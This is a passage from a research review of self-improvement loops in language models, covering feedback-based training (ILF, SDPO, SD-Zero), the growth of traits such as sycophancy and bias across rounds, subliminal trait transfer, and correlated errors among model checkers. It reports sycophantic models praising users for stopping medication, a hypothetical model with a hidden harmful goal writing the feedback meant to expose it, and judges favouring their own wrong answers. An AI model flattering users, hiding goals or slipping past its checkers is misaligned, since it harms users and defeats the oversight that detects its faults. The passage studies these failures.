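ILF raised the success rate by ten percentage points, while InstructGPT's comments and repairs gave no improvement. When Chen and colleagues used more of InstructGPT's comments and repairs, covering up to 200 tasks, performance improved only modestly. They kept only the repairs that passed the tests, but the results still fell short of ILF, which used 122 human comments in total.

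The human comments may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison also changed which model wrote the repairs. In ILF, a fine-tuned copy of CodeGen-Mono wrote them, so they probably resembled the programs that the model being trained already tended to write. InstructGPT, a different model, wrote the other repairs. Style evidently matters, because training on MBPP's own correct solutions lowered the success rate on a single attempt.

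A better test of the comments kept the repairing model the same and shuffled the comments between tasks. On tasks that CodeGen-Mono had failed thirty times, it found a repair within ten attempts 13.8% of the time with the right comment and 4.0% of the time with a comment meant for another task. The content of the comment therefore mattered, although even the right comment seldom led to a repair before the model was trained on repairs. After training on 44 human repairs, the model was given thirty attempts at each task and found at least one working repair for 61% of them.

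Chen and colleagues also read fifty comments by people and fifty by InstructGPT. The human comments addressed 1.8 bugs on average, and none were irrelevant. InstructGPT's addressed 1.1 bugs on average, and 8% were irrelevant. InstructGPT often repaired a program correctly after commenting on it incorrectly, so a successful revision doesn't prove that the critique was sound. The more bugs a human comment addressed, the less often the model's repair passed the tests.

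### Three rounds of comments

Most ILF experiments stop after one round, so they can't show whether new comments on the updated model's drafts keep helping. Scheurer and colleagues ran up to three rounds of 100 comments each. They compared the resulting models with GPT-3 trained on the same number of revisions, all from the first round. The table shows how often people preferred the multi-round model's summaries.

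| How the researchers trained the multi-round model | Two rounds, 200 revisions | Three rounds, 300 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued training the previous round's model | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Trained the original GPT-3 on all rounds together | 48.9% | 55.6% |

The standard error is 1.9 points, so only the 55.6% is clearly different from an even split. When each round of training continued from the last, as is usual, the loop did no better than collecting all the comments at the start. The 55.6% came from retraining the model from the beginning, and it suggests that the later comments did contain something new. Scheurer and colleagues suspect that continued training made the model forget what it had learned earlier, and that retraining avoided this.

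The test was too small to be conclusive. The researchers didn't tune the training settings equally well for every model, and they couldn't explain why the retrained model showed no gain after two rounds. A different model wrote the revisions throughout. The researchers also measured overall preference, so a flaw that people pointed out in the first round could have returned in the third without affecting the result much.

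### Using a comment to judge each token

In ILF, a comment is useful only if a model can turn it into a complete, improved answer. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a form of on-policy self-distillation that avoids this requirement. The teacher is again the same model, but its prompt contains feedback from the programming environment, such as an error message or a failed test, instead of the right answer.

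SDPO scores each token of an attempt by how much the feedback changes the model's probability of writing it. For a question *x*, feedback *f* and an attempt *y*, the score for the token at position *t* is

*A*ₜ = log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) − log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎).

A positive score makes the token more likely in future, and a negative score makes it less likely. SDPO also scores the other tokens the model might have written at that position.

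In one example, the model is asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*. Its program includes *n*, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher's probabilities are close to the model's for nearly the whole program, but lower for the "+ 1" where the upper end of the range is set to *n* + 1. Suppose the model gave "+ 1" a probability of 90% without the feedback and 5% with it. That token's score would be log(0.05/0.9), or about −2.9, while a token equally likely either way would score zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed program the same negative score.

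Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. They also tried something close to ILF, fine-tuning the model on successful revisions it had written after seeing the feedback. That model solved 42.7%, so judging the model's own attempts worked better than imitating its revisions.

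Training and the final evaluation seem to have used the same problems, with half of each problem's tests held back during training. The results therefore show that feedback helps a model solve the problems it practises on, but are weaker evidence that it helps with new ones. Separate experiments on science questions and tool use tested new questions, and SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. In these experiments, the feedback for a failed attempt was one of the model's own successful attempts at the same question.

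On the programming problems, the researchers also varied what the teacher could read. The table gives the teacher's accuracy before training and the trained model's accuracy within 60 steps.

| Information in the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| One of the model's own correct solutions, if it had any | 42.4% | 42.6% |
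| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed attempt | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error messages hardly improved a teacher that already had a correct solution, but they greatly affected what the trained model learned. Adding the failed attempt to the teacher's prompt made things worse. The teacher's new program then produced the same test output as the failed one in 30.0% of cases, up from 10.1%. A model that rereads its own mistake may repeat it, even when the feedback shows that the program failed.

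SDPO also needs a model that can make good use of feedback. Its advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and small for the smaller ones, and it did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Outside feedback also did not keep training stable by itself. When the teacher was always an exact copy of the current model, the best accuracy was 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A frozen teacher reached 48.8%, and one kept close to the original model reached 50.6%.

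### Comments that follow the model's own steps

Since SDPO compares predictions token by token, the wording of the feedback affects what the model learns. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared two kinds of help for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on difficult mathematics problems. The teacher's prompt contained either a reference solution or a critique from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which had read both that solution and the student's attempt. The critique copied the student's correct steps word for word, replaced the first wrong step and continued from there in the student's style.

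| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common of 12 answers is right | At least one of 12 answers is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only (GRPO) | 19.7% | 26.7% | 76.7% |
| Reference solution | 30.6% | 43.3% | 86.7% |
| Critique that follows the student's steps | 35.8% | 56.7% | 90.0% |

The critique's advantage in average accuracy was 5.27 percentage points. Kara and Ersoy explain it using the token scores. A reference solution may use a different method or notation from the student's, so the teacher gives low scores even to correct steps. Training then changes the student's style as well as correcting its errors. With the critique, the scores were mostly positive until the faulty step, where they turned sharply negative.

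Small changes to the critique removed this effect. When the critique confirmed that a solution was correct without repeating the steps, the scores again turned negative throughout. When it quoted the wrong step and then corrected it, the scores were overwhelmingly positive, so training would have reinforced the error. Kara and Ersoy suggest that the teacher copies whatever is in its prompt, which may also be why including the failed attempt weakened SDPO. People often quote a mistake before correcting it, so ordinary human comments may need rewriting before a method like this can use them.

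The evidence is thin, though. There were only 30 test problems, so the 13.3-point gap in the middle column is a difference of four problems. For each measure, the researchers also reported each method's best result from any point in training, and they used the same 30 problems to choose it. The critic could see the reference solution, so the experiment doesn't show what a critic could do without it.

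### Feedback from a larger model, or a verdict alone

Human comments are expensive, so Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to criticise the answers of Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model answers a question, reads the critique and answers again. The aim is to improve the first answers it gives later, when no critique is available.

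Ordinary reinforcement learning on both answers often failed to achieve this. It taught the model to use a critique, but in most of the tests its unaided answers were little better than with GRPO alone. Song, Chen and colleagues therefore train the model to give the second answer in response to the original question. The weight on each second answer is

reward for the second answer − average reward for the first answers.

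If second answers were compared only with one another, the model would often have nothing to learn from. When it is right 95% of the time after reading the critique, a group of eight second answers will all be right about two thirds of the time, so each reward will equal the group's average. Under the formula above, if only a quarter of the first answers were right, each correct second answer still gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The model therefore also learns from failed revisions, which ILF discards.

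An alternative method also trains the model to predict the critique. The table shows the accuracy of first answers with no critique available. Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, and WritingBench scores are out of ten.

| Test | Untrained model | GRPO | Trained on second answers | Trained to predict critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
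| Shortest path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, after training on DAPO | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024, after training on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were very large on puzzles and modest on mathematics. Song, Chen and colleagues point out that the test puzzles closely resembled the training puzzles, while the mathematics tests differed more from the training problems. In some cases, the critiques corrected a habit that rewards alone had not, such as claiming that every problem was impossible to solve.

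The content of the critiques mattered. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the trained student model did worse on both MATH-500 and Knights and Knaves. But the critic was about thirty times the size of the student, so part of the gain may come from the critic's greater knowledge, and the student could also pick up any blind spots the critic has.

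Learning to predict critiques could in principle reduce a model's blind spots directly, because the model practises finding the faults that an outside critic finds. After this training, the model's own criticism improved its answers more, although the gains levelled off after a few rounds of revision. In the earlier GPT-3 experiment, by contrast, practice at writing comments led to worse summaries. That experiment had only 5,000 examples and no reward for the final answer.

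*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses no written critique. Its method, SD-Zero, uses an answer key to tell the model whether its attempt was right, and the model works out the correction itself. The model does this poorly at first. Before SD-Zero training, revising its attempts after being told whether they were right raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a mathematics competition by only 1.1 percentage points.

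SD-Zero therefore begins by training the model to revise. After a wrong attempt, the researchers add the words "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a correct attempt, they ask the model to rephrase the solution. They keep about 6,000 cases in which the new answer is correct and train the model on each whole sequence, including the failed attempt that ILF would delete.

In the next phase, the model that has learned to revise becomes the teacher. It scores new attempts token by token, and the only feedback it gets is whether each final answer was right. On wrong attempts, it disagreed mostly with a small share of the tokens, so a single verdict became a fairly specific correction. In one example, it marked down a faulty symmetry argument and favoured a solution using coordinates.

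Across eight tests of mathematics and programming, the average score rose from 49.8% to 60.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 41.1% to 51.5% for Olmo 3 7B. With the same questions and a similar number of generated answers, GRPO reached 53.1% and 44.8%, respectively. Skipping the revision training left only a marginal improvement. That training may explain why a verdict alone worked here but did poorly for Song, Chen and colleagues, whose model was not separately trained to use one.

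A second round of training, with the improved model as the teacher, added at least three more points on one mathematics test. Every attempt was still checked against the answer key, so this is evidence that gains can continue over two rounds with an outside check, but not that the model can keep improving without one.

### Why correct feedback sometimes fails

All these methods depend on the model changing its predictions in response to feedback. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how fully models incorporate feedback under nearly ideal conditions. A model attempted a problem, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and often a full solution, explained what was wrong without revealing the answer. The model could try up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback in its prompt.

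The researchers tested three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, on nine sets of questions. Detailed feedback helped a great deal. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 percentage points higher than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four attempts, and every model levelled off below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback correctly. On AIME, even the best models ended 15–25% short of that level.

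For most of the errors that Claude 3.7 with extended reasoning still made at the end, the feedback was clear and accurate, but the model did not follow it. On multiple-choice questions, the models often went back to the same one or two wrong options instead of ruling out each option in turn. Forbidding earlier wrong answers and making sampling more random helped but did not close the gap. Jiang and colleagues found no explanation in the models' confidence or in how familiar the subject was. Different models also got stuck on different questions.

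Learned habits can be hard to overcome, even with feedback. In one artificial task, models had to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16 instead of base 10. None exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts, although some of the feedback was faulty. On ordinary five-digit multiplication, both versions of Claude became almost perfect.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow feedback better. The same limit appears in the ILF experiments, where about half of the main flaws remained after one revision with a comment. A revise-and-train loop therefore has to fix errors as well as find them. If a final check removes failed revisions, the comment has no effect on training and the error stays in the model. Without that check, the model trains on the flawed revision.

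Training on the feedback may get around some of this resistance. Hübotter and colleagues applied SDPO separately to individual programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved, updating the model's weights after each batch of sixteen attempts. On the nine hardest problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs. Repeated sampling without feedback succeeded in 41.5% of runs, and keeping the accumulated feedback in the prompt succeeded in 35.6%. After 321 attempts, SDPO solved one problem that neither of the other methods solved.

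On 78% of the hard problems in this experiment, the model's accuracy was initially zero even with feedback in its prompt. Still, the feedback changed its predictions enough for many small updates to add up to a solution. This is an important advantage over ReST-EM and GRPO, which learn nothing from a problem until the model solves it. However, the researchers counted only problems that at least one method solved, so the success rates are higher than they would be for hard problems in general.

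### When training removes expressions of doubt

Because the teacher is given the solution, it may assign a low probability to "Wait" and other words the student writes when stopping to check a step. Self-distillation then makes the student less likely to write them. For example, if the student gives "Wait" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 1%, the token's score is about −3.

This is the mechanism behind the March 2026 finding that a well-informed teacher can suppress a student's expressions of uncertainty and harm its reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Losing these expressions could seriously worsen blind spots. Adding "Wait" after a planted error prompted many models to correct it, so a model that has learned to avoid such words may miss mistakes it has the knowledge to fix.

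In other experiments, the style changed in the same way without the harm. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, yet more accurate. On one chemistry question, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times, wrote that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option. The model trained with SDPO gave a short, confident and correct answer, but it did so by arguing that such molecules usually fall within a certain range and picking the option that fitted. That method would work poorly for an unusual molecule.

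SD-Zero's revision training made the model write longer answers with more phrases such as "let me start over". Self-distillation then roughly halved their length and removed many of those phrases, while accuracy kept rising. After self-distillation, the model still gained 5.3 percentage points from revising, compared with 5.0 before. In that test, though, the model was told which attempts were wrong, based on the answer key, so the result doesn't show how often it would have noticed the errors itself.

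The risk may be greater for reasoning models, whose long solutions often include false starts that turn out to be useful. A teacher model that has the answer may treat these as mistakes. When He and colleagues used worked solutions to self-distil Qwen3-4B with its reasoning phase switched on, the model's scores on competition mathematics fell.

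## Do unnoticed biases and character traits grow from round to round?

Checking answers against a key won't catch flattery, a political slant or a fondness for certain words, because an answer with any of these can still be correct. These traits are also blind spots if the model misses them when it checks its own work. When AI companies began training models on model-written feedback, an early worry was that this would amplify the models' failures. In Constitutional AI, for instance, the model that critiques a reply has the same faults as the model that wrote it. The most serious worry was about a model with a hidden harmful goal, because that model would also write the feedback meant to expose it. These worries weren't based on experiments, which at that point had shown more benefit than harm.

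### Seven traits, copied from model to model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether traits grow from round to round. They fine-tuned a model on examples of one trait, had it write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The seven traits were sycophancy, misalignment (mostly reckless advice), misanthropy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone they called "bliss", and pessimism about Nvidia shares. The sycophantic model, for example, called a user's plan to replace all their books with rocks a "genius move".

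GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to twelve questions from 1 to 100 for the trait. If *s* is a model's score, Roe and colleagues counted the trait as growing when

*s*(model after round *j*) − *s*(seeded model) ≥ 15 for some *j* ≥ 4.

This rule can miss slow growth. A trait that gained two points a round would be only 12 points up after six rounds.

In the main supervised loops, each round fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, so the trait could pass to the next round only through the text. Some loops used chat replies and others used free-form documents, which resemble the web pages that future models may learn from. The trait grew in 12 of the 270 document runs but otherwise mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, the bliss trait lasted for 20 rounds of chat training without getting stronger. The paper's title comes from the term "idempotent", which describes an operation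 that changes nothing further when repeated.

The rare cases of growth depended on small details. Optimism grew when the seeded model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it faded almost to nothing by the sixth round. Roe and colleagues then reran cases of growth in chat training with new random seeds. Growth recurred in 43 of 170 reruns that kept the same seeded model, but in only 1 of 170 that retrained the seeded model as well. The second figure probably overstates how fragile growth is, because many retrained models never learned the trait well and had little to pass on. Hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 reruns from the same seeded models.

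When a trait grew, the text usually got worse as well. The most optimistic models wrote strings of lucky emojis, and the most hopeless ones repeated "I'm sorry". A developer would notice either problem. Sycophancy was an exception, because the replies stayed fairly fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or choosing essential oils over surgery.

### Why the preference step and the restart matter

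Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make one more likely relative to the other. For a prompt *x*, a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, DPO lowers

−log σ( β [ log π(*y*⁺ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*) ] ).

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the same model at the start of the round, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to π₀.

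Roe and colleagues used the latest model's replies as the preferred ones and the original model's replies as the rejected ones, as if users always liked the newest version best. They compared loops that continued from the previous round's model with loops that restarted from the original model.

| Training in each round | Restart from the original model | Continue from the previous model |
|---|---|---|
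| Imitate the latest model's documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No growth in tests on one small model |
| Prefer the latest model's replies (DPO) | Mostly no growth | Strong growth in optimism and bliss, moderate in misanthropy, very slight in misalignment |

A model trained to imitate its predecessor stops changing once it writes the same way, so the trait can persist but not grow, and imperfect copying tends to weaken it. In the odds calculation for filtering, this loop accepts every output at the same rate, so the trait gains no advantage.

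DPO trains on the difference between two replies. The quantity above keeps falling as the model separates them further, so the model can end up with more of the trait than the preferred replies had. The gap between the two replies can be very small at first. Traits also grew when the rejected replies came from the model two rounds back, even though early models scored almost the same.

Whether a trait grows from round to round depends on whether each round restarts from the original model or continues from the previous round's model. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one round of DPO raises a trait by 8 points. After five rounds, a loop that continues is 40 points up, while one that restarts is still only about 8 points up. Continuing also changes the reference model, π₀, so the penalty for change measures distance from the previous round's model and nothing keeps the loop near the original.

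Among the restarted DPO loops, the trait grew only in the one that combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and its trait scores stopped rising after the second round. In the loops that continued instead of restarting, the judge's coherence scores often stayed high as the trait grew, although sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case, because a model can become more biased and still seem to work.

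However, the researchers built the preference into the experiment, and nobody judged the replies. In a real loop, whether a trait grows depends on whether the judge favours it. People who enjoy agreement might reward sycophancy, and a model that overrates its own refinements might reward its own habits.

### A habit that nobody planted

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a judge did favour a trait. It traces the growing tendency of the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies. No test score fell, and OpenAI began investigating after users complained that the model was overly familiar.

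The habit came mainly from training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful style tended to score replies higher if they mentioned these creatures.

The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without that personality. OpenAI found many of these creatures in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It describes a loop in which the reward makes the habit more common and fine-tuning on the model's own outputs then reinforces it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started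 training before the company found the cause.

The case fits the DPO results, since a reward pushed the habit in one direction and later training strengthened it. OpenAI did not run the loop without the reward or without the reused text, so it is uncertain how much the reused text contributed.

### Biases the model already had

Restarting helps most against a trait that the original model lacks. If the original model already has a bias, every restart brings it back.

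*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, produced more right-leaning articles after repeated training on its own outputs. The researchers first fine-tuned it on 1,518 American political articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets, then repeatedly on its own continuations of those articles. A classifier labelled 46.8% of the model's articles right-leaning at first, then 53.7%, and 67.6% by the sixth generation.

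This loop differs in two ways from the supervised loops in which traits rarely grew. Each round continued from the previous model, and GPT-2 always wrote its most likely continuation instead of sampling. The second difference may matter more, as *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) explains with an example. Suppose two thirds of the female health workers in a set of photographs are nurses and one third are doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always picks the likeliest label calls them all nurses, and the next model learns from those labels. A model that samples its labels calls about two thirds of them nurses, so the proportion stays the same.

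They found a similar difference in text from GPT-2, even though they restarted from the original weights in every round. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose only from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its text, but from 2.5 to 5.7 when it searched for the most likely text. Restarting therefore doesn't prevent a model's tendencies from growing if the training text exaggerates them.

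New human data can limit the growth. If each round adds *m* human examples and *k* model-written ones, Taori and Hashimoto proved that the total increase in bias is at most

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ,

where δ is the most bias that one round of training can add to what is in its data. When people write half the new examples, the limit is 2δ, and when they write a fifth, it is 5δ. The quotation marks exceeded the predicted limit, probably because the researchers estimated δ from the first model and later rounds added more.

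Human data also has to be free of the bias in question. When Wang and colleagues kept a tenth of the balanced human articles in every round, the right-leaning share was down to 41.9% after ten generations. In another test that started with only centrist articles, keeping some human articles preserved text quality, but the centrist share still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

A falling score on general tests may also come too late to warn of a growing bias. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) measured how differently a model identifies people's occupations from biographies of women and of men. It reports that this gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 during repeated training on human text but reached 14 to 20 on model-written text. The gap generally grew before there was much drop in scores on MMLU, the test of academic subjects. The loss of coherence that accompanied most growth in the seeded traits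 may therefore offer little protection against an ordinary social bias.

Theories of iterated learning, which began as an account of how languages and cultures change, suggest why seeded traits and existing biases could behave differently. Each learner combines the evidence it receives with its prior leanings:

probability of a belief given the data ∝ probability of the data given the belief × prior probability of the belief.

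If every learner has the same prior and learns only from the previous learner's output, the prior influences the result in every round, while the first learner's data has less and less effect. Traits that agree with the prior should therefore grow, and traits that go against it should fade. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves a result of this kind and reports support for it from a DPO experiment on length bias. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning and argues that passing on more text, such as 50,000 passages per round, slows the growth of a bias without stopping it.

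### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait can pass from one model to another even after all the training text that shows it has been deleted, an effect called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. If the same thing happened in a revise-and-train loop, a reviewer could read every revision without finding the trait.

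Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. It appeared under LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a matrix of original weights *W*₀ and learns a correction to it:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

*B* and *A* are small matrices, α sets the size of the correction, and the rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be. In one test on a Qwen model, the trait was a love of wolves. The model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on the numbers, it mentioned them in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained directly.

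The system prompt, the standing instructions that open a conversation, also had to be the same in training and testing. At rank 32, removing it for the test reduced the figure from 50.4% to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait. But many developers use LoRA, and a loop could easily keep the same system prompt throughout. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in OpenAI models. They trained these through a service whose fine-tuning method isn't public, so the results on open models may not apply to them.

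### What changes when the model also revises

None of these experiments had the model revise its drafts before training on them. Revision could remove a trait that the model rates as a fault, but it could also strengthen one that the model rates as an improvement, such as extra hedging or praise. Even supervised training would then push the model consistently towards that trait.

A restart might not help much in that case, because the revised text carries the trait into the next round. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each revision adds 5 points of a trait and a restarted model picks up 90% of the trait in its training text. The trait would then level off at 45 points above the original model, since 0.9 × (45 + 5) = 45. If the model picked up only half, the trait would level off at 5 points above the original.

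The closest experiment tested repeated revision without training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026), six models rewrote their own system prompts until they chose to stop or reached a limit. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the stated values, even in a GPT-4o run with over 100 changes. But the study measured only what the prompts contained, and a sycophantic model can keep flattering users even after writing "be honest" in its own prompt.

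Behavioural tests can also be misleading. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers were no worse when three quarters of the advice was harmful than when none was, and changed clearly only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same models' answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose, in line with readings of their internal activations. A developer who tested a loop only with reasoning switched on could miss a trait that had been growing for several rounds.

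## How independent must the checker be, and how much outside checking is enough?

Developers often have a second model check the outputs that go into training. This check comes from outside the model being trained, but the two models have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may miss the same errors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that the quality of the checking limits how much a model really improves.

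### Different models, same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In another dataset, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

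The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. A checker like this accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake, so its blind-spot rate is

β = P(checker is wrong too, given that the model is wrong) × P(same wrong answer, given that both are wrong).

If the checker gets half of the model's failed questions wrong, and the two give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, β is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. In the experiment, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company or family. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge rejects every right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. If such a judge supplied the training rewards, it would penalise a student model for becoming more accurate than the judge.

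Most checkers read the solution instead of comparing final answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of tasks. It estimated how much accuracy would rise if a model kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. The gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The study counted a base model and its fine-tuned version as separate families, so it may have underestimated the benefit of real independence.

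Showing the model a better answer doesn't reliably help either. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models choose between their own answer and another model's. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on a mathematics problem and the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Stronger models were better judges overall, but they favoured their own answers more when those answers were wrong. Writing out long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias.

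Even a checker with a different design can fail in the same places. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied decision models, which assign a probability to each permitted verdict and write no text. They took 84 of the most confident errors that one such model, Jev, made when grading essays, dialogues and other texts, and had three language models judge the same items. The language models repeated Jev's error in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

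Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. On items that several people had rated, Jev made 72 confident errors, 62 of them where the raters disagreed. Still, the overlap meant that combining the two kinds of judge could help only a little. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to one of these language models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers chose the cut-off for uncertainty in hindsight.

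### Better students and better checkers

A student's errors can also become harder to catch as the student improves. Rajput and colleagues used the same checker, GPT-4o mini, to check the solutions that Qwen2.5 models of different sizes gave to grade-school word problems. The blind-spot rate rose from 0.12 for the student with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.55 for the one with 14 billion. Results for the three largest students, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, were too close to tell apart.

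Larger students usually make fewer errors, so a higher β doesn't have to mean more unseen error, but here it apparently did. Each student got roughly 70 to 170 of 300 problems wrong, so unseen error was at most about 7% of all answers for the smallest student and at least about 13% for the 14-billion-parameter one. However, 70 wrong answers is a lot for a model of that size on grade-school problems. The program that compared answers with the key may have marked some right ones wrong. If so, the checker was correct to accept them and the true β was lower.

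On harder mathematics problems, Rajput and colleagues kept the 7-billion-parameter student and changed the checker. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers (β = 0.42). GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5% of them (β ≈ 0.05), but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which means it also rejected about 15% of the right ones.

Those rejections were expensive in the system studied, where a costly model answers the question whenever the student's answer fails the check. They matter less in a loop that only filters training data. By the same figures, wrong answers would make up at least 21% of the accepted data with GPT-4o mini and about 4% with GPT-4.1.

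Rajput and colleagues also ran a full training loop on the word problems, with the 7-billion-parameter student and GPT-4o mini as the checker. As in their simulation, the loop's own estimate of the error rate in its delivered answers was far too low, staying near 3% while the true rate moved between 14% and 32%. They ran the loop only once, and another run might give different figures, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

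No version of the loop improved a student, whichever model wrote the corrections, and training eventually broke the students' output format. The experiment therefore shows that a checker can miss a decline, but it does not test the predicted error floor.

### Adding more checkers

If four checkers each miss an error 40% of the time, independently of one another, all four miss it only 2.6% of the time. Correlated errors remove much of this advantage. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges as

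*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

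The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. The majority verdict of independent judges with the same ability would have been right on about 94%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar shortfall in a panel of ten open models, which were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

Instead of following the majority, a training loop can discard an output if any checker objects. In Kohli's test, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. Requiring unanimity would cut the error rate from 28% to about 9%, but it would also discard two thirds of the items. Some of the remaining errors may be debatable, since a third of the 1,000 items came from those on which human annotators disagreed most.

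Rajput and colleagues tried the same rule in their simulation, using four checkers with independent blind regions. Delivered error fell from 25% to 14%, but each input required four checks. Real models would probably gain less because their blind spots overlap.

### Training the checker with reference solutions

The checker can be a copy of the drafting model if it learns from something outside. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, build on the observation that a model can often locate a flaw by comparing an attempt with a reference solution, even if it can't find the flaw unaided. Their method applies on-policy self-distillation to checking:

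1. The model attempts a problem.
2. A copy that can see the reference solution acts as the teacher. It judges the attempt and explains what is wrong.
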